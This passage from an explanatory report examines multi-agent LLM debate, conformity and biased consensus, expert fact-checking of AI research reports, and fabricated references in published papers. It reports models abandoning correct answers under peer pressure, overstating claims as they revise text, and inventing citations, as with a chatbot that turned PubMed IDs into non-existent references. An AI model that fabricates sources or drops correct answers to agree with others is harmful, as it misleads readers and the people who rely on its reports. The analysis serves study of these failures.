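In mathematics, copies of Qwen scored slightly higher by reconsidering their answers alone than by debating, and higher still after reading about unrelated problems. All three scores were well above the 25.6% for a single answer. Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

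Ministral's collapse in mathematics fits the flip model. During debate, its copies abandoned right answers 70% of the time and corrected wrong ones 11% of the time, rates that would lower accuracy to about 13%. Qwen's copies abandoned right answers in mathematics only 7% of the time and corrected wrong ones 19% of the time, which would raise accuracy to about 73%. Yet Qwen's debating team did worse than its self-correcting one. Comparing accuracy before and after a debate can therefore make debate look useful even when self-correction would have improved accuracy more.

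The set-up may have put debate at a disadvantage. Each copy saw only about the first 140 tokens of another copy's reasoning, so the decisive step may often have been missing. Longer excerpts might have helped debate work better, but they would have required more compute.

Hao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, an older but much larger model. The copies answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On those questions, they changed 37% of their answers when asked to reconsider alone.

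In the published counts for this condition, the copies began with about 1,918 right answers and 3,282 wrong ones. They changed 452 of the right answers to wrong ones (24%) and corrected 727 of the wrong ones (22%). The two rates were almost equal, but accuracy still rose from 37% to 42% because most of the answers were wrong to begin with. Reading other copies' full reasoning raised it further, to 46%.

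That extra gain disappeared under majority voting. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% of the time after either self-reflection or full debate. Compared with self-reflection, debate corrected 107 majority answers and made another 107 wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

Among the copies that kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 29% switched to another copy's answer when they saw the others' answers. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. People can't tell from rising agreement alone which kind of switch is happening.

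### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

When copies of a model share a slight bias, debate can turn it into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with a model that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the share of models choosing option A minus the share choosing option B, so it runs from −1 to 1. In its simplest form, the average choice changes each round according to

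next m = tanh((J × m + h) / T)

where J is the pressure to conform, h is the models' own leaning towards A, and T is the amount of randomness in their answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose J = 1, the leaning is weak (h = 0.05) and the models start evenly split. With little randomness (T = 0.5), m rises over five rounds to 0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95, at which point about 97% of the models choose A. With a lot of randomness (T = 2), m is still below 0.05 after five rounds. In a large group, conformity reinforces itself when J/T is above the threshold of 1, while in a small group the change is more gradual.

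Okawa tested 11 models on choices with no right answer, such as picking one of two symbols or deciding whether Jane or John should get a support role. The tests used temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, as a stand-in for T. At low temperatures, weak biases grew into near-complete agreement within a few rounds, as the theory predicts. The same happened in more realistic tasks. Groups choosing investments came to favour American shares, and groups of GPT-3.5 copies judging pairs of responses came to favour those that GPT-3.5 had written. At low temperatures, the judges also agreed less with human verdicts.

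Under this theory, any early lead tends to grow if models conform strongly enough, whereas a majority in the urn model gains no ground on average. That growth would help when the first majority is right and hurt when it is wrong.

### Speaking order and newer models

In many debates, models take turns speaking. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested ten combinations of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using models as recent as Gemini 3 Flash. The group was right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. When the two sides' separate answers differed and the group adopted one of them, it chose the stronger model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last.

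This is one of the better results for debate, because the stronger model alone scored only 62.3%. But each debate contained twelve contributions, and Xu and colleagues did not test the stronger model alone with several attempts or a chance to reconsider. The experiments with GPT-4o and the small models suggest that extra attempts or reconsideration could account for some of the gain.

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect of order in a different set-up, where the models had already written their answers and the team changed only the order in which each model read them. Placing the right answers last improved accuracy by up to about 22%. The two results are compatible, because speaking first influences what the others write, while the last answer in a finished list may carry more weight with the model reading it.

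Most of the negative results come from small models or models from 2024. Hao and colleagues also tested two newer models. When asked to reconsider disputed questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a separate test, when a peer gave a wrong answer with a plausible explanation, GPT-4o adopted it in 87% of cases, Qwen3-Plus in 54% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 37%. The team had picked questions on which GPT-4o was easily misled, so the comparison exaggerates its weakness.

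Qian tested the GPT-5.6 models and two open models on 50 questions about political and social issues. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet more than 92% of final choices were the same as the initial ones. These questions have no right answers, so the study can't show whether debate makes newer models more accurate. It suggests that a transcript full of objections is weak evidence that the models reconsidered. None of these studies measures how debate affects accuracy for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

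### Agreement without evidence

Suppose three models discuss how often human reviewers miss errors, and none of them can look anything up. This is a hypothetical debate, but each step resembles behaviour in the experiments:

- Before the debate, one model cites Hallworth and Perić for the claim that reviewers miss a third of errors. The other two give no figure.
- In the first round, the second model adopts the claim because it is the only specific answer available.
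- In the second round, the third model sees two answers citing the same study and adopts it too.
- In the third round, nobody objects, and the debate ends with all three models in agreement.

The study still doesn't exist, and the group has no more evidence than it had at the start. To see how misleading the agreement is, suppose a reference is initially as likely to be real as fake, and a model is four times as likely to cite it if it is real. One citation makes the odds that it is real 4 to 1, an 80% chance. Three independent citations would make the odds 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a 98% chance. But the second and third models copied the first, so the chance should stay at 80%. In the experiment with invented people, Llama 3.2 made a similar mistake with copied news reports.

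Debate can expose some invented facts. If three copies of a model each make up a different reference, their first answers will conflict. Du and colleagues found that copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and then leave those facts out, which may explain why the biographies improved. This works only if the copies answer separately first and don't share a false belief.

Models can also drop a qualifier as they revise each other's text. The hypothetical example below starts with an accurate account of the AAAI-26 survey and ends with the overstatement in the original example paragraph.

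| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| First draft | In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. |
| Round 1 | A survey found the AI reviews better than human ones at identifying technical errors. |
| Round 2 | The AI reviews were better than human ones at identifying technical errors. |
| Round 3 | The AI reviews were more accurate than human ones. |

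The first revision presents an opinion as a finding, the second drops the survey, and the third generalises from one skill to overall accuracy. Each sentence is close to the one before it, so a model that compares only neighbouring versions could easily approve every change. Comparing the last sentence with the paper would immediately show the problem.

Common measures of text quality can miss this kind of damage. Choi and colleagues had models debate and revise summaries of news articles for three rounds. They scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The scores barely changed, at 0.27, 0.28 and 0.28. This shows that the summaries didn't get drastically worse, but a summary can lose "respondents rated" and still share nearly all its words with the reference. The AAAI system's finished reviews are more direct evidence of loss,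 because they left out some of the planted errors that an earlier pass had caught. However, those reviews came from drafting and revision rather than debate.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) look for signs that models are copying each other. One of their measures is whether disagreement collapses in a single round. If the spread of opinions falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.1, the second drop accounts for 0.8 of the total fall of 0.9, which suggests that the models rushed to agree. In tests on questions with known answers, debates that scored better on such measures were more often right. But a slow, balanced discussion of the Hallworth and Perić study could still score well, because none of the measures involves looking the study up.

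### How well the remedies work

The best-supported remedy is to collect independent answers and vote without debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that three copies of a model debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tests. That advantage disappeared against a vote among nine independent answers, which uses the same number of responses. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the models share.

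**Fewer rounds.** In the same study, mixed teams were right 84.6% of the time after one round and 87.2% after two, and did not improve further in up to five rounds. Stopping after the first exchange therefore saves money without losing accuracy, and on common-sense questions it avoids a later decline. Figures in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) imply about 82% accuracy for debates that ended after one round and below 50% for longer ones. Models agree sooner on easy questions, so this difference doesn't show that stopping early makes answers better.

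Mixing models gives uneven results. It helped in tests by Xu and colleagues, and Okawa found that groups of different models reached a weaker biased consensus than groups of copies. However, a weak member can make a stronger one less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models debate whether answers were correct. The best team of different models scored 84.5%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone. Even in a team of three copies of that model, the others persuaded a correct copy to abandon its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases where the copies disagreed at first.

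Du and colleagues found in 2023 that prompts encouraging models to trust their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers. Xu and colleagues gained 1.6 percentage points by making the stronger model less agreeable and lost 5.1 points by making it more agreeable, but this method requires knowing which model is stronger. Hao and colleagues instead predicted which copies were most likely to adopt another's answer and told those copies to think independently. This prevented some harmful switches and some useful ones, with no detectable change in accuracy.

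Zhang and colleagues placed the most common answer last, using it as a stand-in for the right answer, which nobody knows in advance. This improved accuracy on logic puzzles by 8.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.0% for GPT-4o-mini. The method also gives extra weight to a majority that may be wrong.

None of these experiments required the debaters to open a source before changing an answer. The version in which right answers stayed fixed added about 12 percentage points, which suggests how much outside evidence could help. In a factual check, a database record or a passage from the source could have a similar effect by giving the models a reason to keep a right answer that the others reject. Hao and colleagues likewise recommend debate mainly where somebody can check the answers independently. For a reference like Hallworth and Perić, that means searching for the study before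 the first round, and the debate is unnecessary if the search settles the matter.

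## What human checkers add and where they fail

Human checkers can notice errors, such as using a survey of opinions to prove accuracy. They also take responsibility for the text by deciding what it should claim and accepting the consequences if it is wrong. If a database search finds no record of Hallworth and Perić's study, for example, a person still has to decide whether to cut the reference, and someone's name will be on the published paragraph.

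If a model became better than any person at a job that needs only ability, it would make sense to give the model that job. Responsibility would stay with people, because arXiv can ban an author for a year but would achieve nothing by banning a model.

| Check | What a person supplies | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Opening the source, or tracking it down when the databases have no record | Mostly responsibility, since a program can do most of the searching |
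| Support | Judging whether the claim is stronger or broader than the source allows | Ability |
| Novelty | Setting the standard for "new" and comparing the idea with the closest earlier work | Responsibility for the standard, ability for the comparison |
| Formal proof | Confirming that the formal statement is the intended one | Both, since reading the definitions takes skill but only people can say what they meant |
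| Whole text | Answering for the result | Responsibility |

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how well specialists find mistakes in reports by AI research agents. They recruited PhD students who had each published at least one first-author paper in their field. Each student wrote six research questions for three research agents to answer, then chose three of the resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests five students took part.

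The students checked about 40 claims per report, mostly important or risky ones, and marked each as supported, inconclusive or contradicted. They had to compare each claim with the scientific literature as well as the source it cited, which makes this broader than a support check.

Of the 621 claims, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The team had planted an error in 120 of them, such as a made-up reference, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that the team had confirmed against their sources. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

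Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Because 120 of the claims contained planted errors, a person who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, if any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching an error. At most 23 of the students' 56 mistakes can have been on sound claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors (28%) and may have missed as many as 56 (47%).

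A pilot study suggests some reasons why human checkers fail. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single hard claim can take hours to check. The checkers' attention faded over long sessions. Working even slightly outside their speciality made them slower and less accurate, and a second checker who knew the topic less well often deferred to the first.

### Judging disputes with a model

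Huang and colleagues then gave the same students a different job, called Audit-then-Score. A model also checked the claims, and wherever its verdict differed from the current label, it had to submit that verdict with evidence and reasons. The student compared these with the reasons for the existing label and accepted the change only if the model's case was stronger. The next round started from the new labels and used a better checking system. The students didn't know how good each system was, and the team warned them that both the models' answers and their own earlier ones contained mistakes.

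| Round | System whose objections the students judged | Hidden claims right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 (60.8%) |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 (80.4%) |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 (85.3%) |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) |

The three rounds of disputes took the students about half as long as the first round of labeling. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when auditing than when labeling claims from scratch.

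Perhaps the students simply believed whatever the model told them. The published breakdown of the first round of disputes makes it possible to test this. Its percentages correspond to these counts:

| Before the dispute | Claims | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, model right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, model wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Student and model both wrong | 16 | 0 |

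The model was right on 104 of the 143 claims (72.7%). Students would have matched that score by always deferring to it, but they scored 80.4%. They settled 51 of the 63 disputes correctly, compared with the 40 they would have got right by always siding with the model.

The same table shows how often students over-trusted the model in a controlled setting, where the team knew the right answers. When a student was right and the model wrong, the student gave up the right answer in 4 of 23 cases (17%). Students were about equally likely to make the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct objection in 8 of 40 cases (20%). With only 23 cases, the true rate of over-trust could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the students had committed to a verdict before seeing the model's, had been warned to be careful, and had a financial reason to be.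 Someone reading a finished report at work usually has none of these safeguards and probably trusts it more.

The first round of disputes corrected none of the 16 claims that both sides got wrong, because without a disagreement there was nothing to judge. These claims made up more than half of the 28 mistakes that remained. A person and a model can share a blind spot, just as two models can. Later rounds fixed some of the remaining mistakes, but only after a better system had raised new objections.

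Growing suspicion could explain part of the improvement. Most of the hidden claims were faulty, so a student who became readier to reject claims would have scored higher without judging any better. Rejecting everything would have beaten the students' score after the first round of disputes and nearly matched their score after the second. Suspicion can't explain all of the final result, since getting 130 right required recognising at least 10 of the 23 sound claims. But the study doesn't report false alarms separately, so it's unclear how many sound claims the students rejected at each stage.

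The students also saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked them without a model's help. In the debate experiments, models often gained as much from reconsidering alone as from reading each other's answers, and people might too. The systems also improved from round to round, so the figures don't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better objections.

A rise of 30 points on 143 claims is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but five students are a small sample of experts, and one careless student could have lowered the first score considerably. The labels seem sound, since the students agreed with 99.3% of them after the team revealed how it had made the test claims.

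The study is good evidence that a specific objection with supporting evidence helps an expert find mistakes. It is weaker evidence that judging disputes is a separate skill and that experts excel at it, because they also learn from the objection where to look.

### A model in the auditor's chair

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge the disputes. Each of the three systems checked the claims alone, then settled the differences between its own answers and another system's. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the other system had been alone. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker system judged. The team's explanation is that the available evidence limits the result more than the judge's skill does.

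That is encouraging for automation, but all three systems ran on OpenAI models, and no auditor, human or model, sees the errors on which both sides agree. Requiring both a human and a model auditor to approve each change had little effect on accuracy, which rose from about 86% to 88% in one round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next.

As a checker on the full test set, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier system. This comparison could favor DeepFact-Eval, because it had produced many of the objections that shaped the final labels. Huang and colleagues' results on the hidden claims are more reliable, because no model could change the answers to those claims.

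### Fabricated references that reviewers passed

Unlike the students in DeepFact, who were looking for errors, reviewers of scientific papers often don't look at the references at all, although checking whether a source exists takes much less expertise than the students' work. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey of 97 researchers in which 76.7% of reviewers didn't check references thoroughly, and 74.5% of respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% in the same survey copied reference entries into their own papers without checking them.

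In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) scanned accepted papers from four leading computer science conferences. They counted references to works that don't exist and references with badly wrong author lists, but not slips such as a wrong year. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were likely fakes. Some award-winning papers had them too. Some of these references may be real, because the team's tool, RefChecker, flagged about half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, though some of those flags may have been for lesser faults.

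*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 fabricated references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Three to five experts reviewed each paper, so the references got through between 159 and 265 reviews in total. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025.

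These studies look only at papers that passed review, so they can't show what share of fabricated references reviewers catch. The programme chairs of ACL 2026, another language-processing conference, say that reviewers found many non-existent references and that the conference rejected those submissions. But when the chairs ran software over the final versions of the accepted papers, they found more than 100 further papers with such references. Senior committee members confirmed every flagged reference by hand before the conference rejected the papers. The reviewers came from the same research community as these committee members, so they probably could have identified the references but didn't check them.

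The problem is sometimes easy to prevent. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain about nine months after publishing it. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the two authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, which identify papers in a medical database, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They didn't check the result. The commentary had more than ten references, and most of them matched nothing in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's rules. An ordinary program could have fetched each reference from its number without a language model.

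When the Lancet audit appeared, journals had neither retracted nor corrected 98.4% of the papers in which it found fabricated references.

### What arXiv and the conferences impose

arXiv's code of conduct makes each author responsible for everything in a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated", in the words that FlowingData (2026) quotes. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for "incontrovertible evidence" that authors hadn't checked a model's output. Such evidence includes fabricated references, a chatbot's remarks to the user left in the text, and placeholder data that nobody replaced. The authors lose the right to post for a year. After that, as Tay explains, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

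Dietterich argues that if the authors didn't check the output, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. That goes a bit too far, since a careless author may still have run a good experiment. But it makes sense as a policy, because readers can't easily tell which parts the author checked. Others doubt that the rule can be enforced, as the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* suggests.

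The ICLR conference rejects papers with fabricated references without a full review, and holds both authors and reviewers responsible for what their models write. Another conference, EMNLP, has arranged for GPTZero's software to scan every reference in every submission and for senior committee members to examine the ones it flags. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar the authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027, according to GPTZero, which has an interest in promoting the arrangement.

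These rules make clear who is responsible, but they mostly penalize failures to check that a source exists, which are the easiest to prove. An author can satisfy them by running a reference checker without opening a source. Search tools built for academics already make that easy. Tay took 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, which find papers in a database before writing about them. A checking service flagged seven, and all seven were real works with faulty records. As Tay points out, the tools can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it, and checking for that remains the author's job.

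### Two tests of research judgement

Experienced people have usually judged whether an idea is worth pursuing. The results of two 2026 tests seem to conflict on whether models can do it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a gap of at least two points.

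The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. The other models were close to chance. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the first 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the first. The two scores in a pair often came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

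Fable 5 reached 60% only with a lot of reasoning, and scored 48% at low effort. It was the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

The human advantage depends partly on how the team selected the pairs. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The filters kept pairs that at least one person found clear, which other people are likely to find clearer too. Experts disagree similarly about novelty. A low score on this test means a model's preferences differ from those of a small group of researchers, who may not always be right about which project would succeed.

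Models made some of their mistakes because they often focused on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told judges not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

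In the other test, a model did better than experts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and people eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model or person designed an experiment, a fixed coding agent carried it out, and the result guided the next experiment. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. The measure of skill is

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs / computing the model needs

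where both have to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison was with the best human attempt on each problem, from a total of 24 experts who worked without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, and one by an expert cost $9,123.

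The two results are compatible because the tasks have little in common. In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem and defined success, and the model learns from a score after each experiment. In TASTE, the model has to judge a whole plan before anybody has tried it, and its choice is checked against an expert's preference rather than the result of an experiment.

In a variation on TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, so the model had to work out for itself how to measure progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts in the comparison still had the score. But the drop fits the idea that models' research judgement is strongest where they can measure the result.

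People were still better at interpreting small differences in results. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. Neither side was especially inventive. A model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no wholly new component in any of them, or in the experts' submissions.

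In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators says it is uncertain whether good judgement on problems with measurable answers will extend to problems without them.

### Dividing the work on the example

Suppose the conference organisers expand their paragraph on AI reviewing into a full proposal with 60 references and 300 cited claims. Software can do the first pass on everything. A program looks up all 60 references and copies the details from the database records, so that no model has to type them. A judge model compares each claim with its source, and a critic from a different model family looks for further faults. Both have to attach a passage or a record to every objection, as the models did in DeepFact. The three faults in the original paragraph would then go like this:

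| In the paragraph | What software does | What it flags | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallworth and Perić (2021) | Searches several databases | No record of the study | Tries a library catalogue, asks whoever submitted the text for a copy, and cuts the reference and its claim if none turns up |
| AI reviews "are more accurate than human ones" | Finds the AAAI-26 paper and compares the sentence with it | The paper reports a survey of opinions | Reads about the survey and rewrites the sentence to say what respondents thought |
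| "A new method" | Searches for the closest earlier work and lists the parts it shares | The panel that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 | Opens that paper, decides whether any difference is large enough to count, and deletes "new" if not |

The organisers should agree on what counts as new before they see the search results, or they may be tempted to choose a standard that their own idea meets. They also have to decide what the panel is for, including whether catching errors matters more than sparing authors from false criticism. If they want it to catch as many planted errors as possible, a model could probably design good experiments to compare voting rules.

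If the software flags 60 of the 300 claims, and a person checks all 60 against the sources and finds that 40 are faulty, the software's precision is 67%. To estimate how many faults the software missed, the person also has to check a random sample of the 240 claims it passed.

If a sample of 60 contains 3 faulty claims, or 5%, there are probably about 12 among the 240. The software would then have caught about 40 of 52 faults, or 77%. The estimate is rough, because another sample could easily have contained one faulty claim or six. If 12 missed faults are too many, the organisers can read the rest or make the judge stricter.

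Finding no faults in a sample doesn't prove that the full set has none. If 11 of the 240 claims were faulty, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 4% of the time, and if 10 were faulty, about 5% of the time. The organisers could therefore be about 95% confident that no more than 10 of the claims are faulty.

But this assumes that the reader recognises every fault in the sample, and the students in DeepFact didn't. If the reader catches only 60% of the faults in the sample, each fault among the 240 has a 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% chance of being found. The chance of finding none is then roughly 0.85 raised to the number of faults, which stays above 5% for up to 18 faults. The organisers can measure the reader's catch rate by slipping some claims with planted errors into the pile, as Huang and colleagues did, and removing them afterwards.

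A random sample also gives every claim the same chance of being checked, regardless of its importance. The reader should separately check the few claims on which the proposal depends, such as the one about accuracy at AAAI-26, even if the software passed them.

Checking 120 claims could still take about 50 hours, and checking all 300 could take 125. These estimates use the rate from DeepFact, where experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all the rounds. Both are probably too high, because comparing a claim with one named source should be quicker than searching the literature.

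If people don't have time to judge every dispute, skipping a few does limited harm. Huang and colleagues recalculated their results as if the students had judged only a random share of the disputes in each round. The final accuracy was 90.9% with all disputes judged, 89.5% with three-quarters of them, and only 76.2% with a quarter.

The person who signs the proposal answers for all 300 claims, including at least some that only software has checked.
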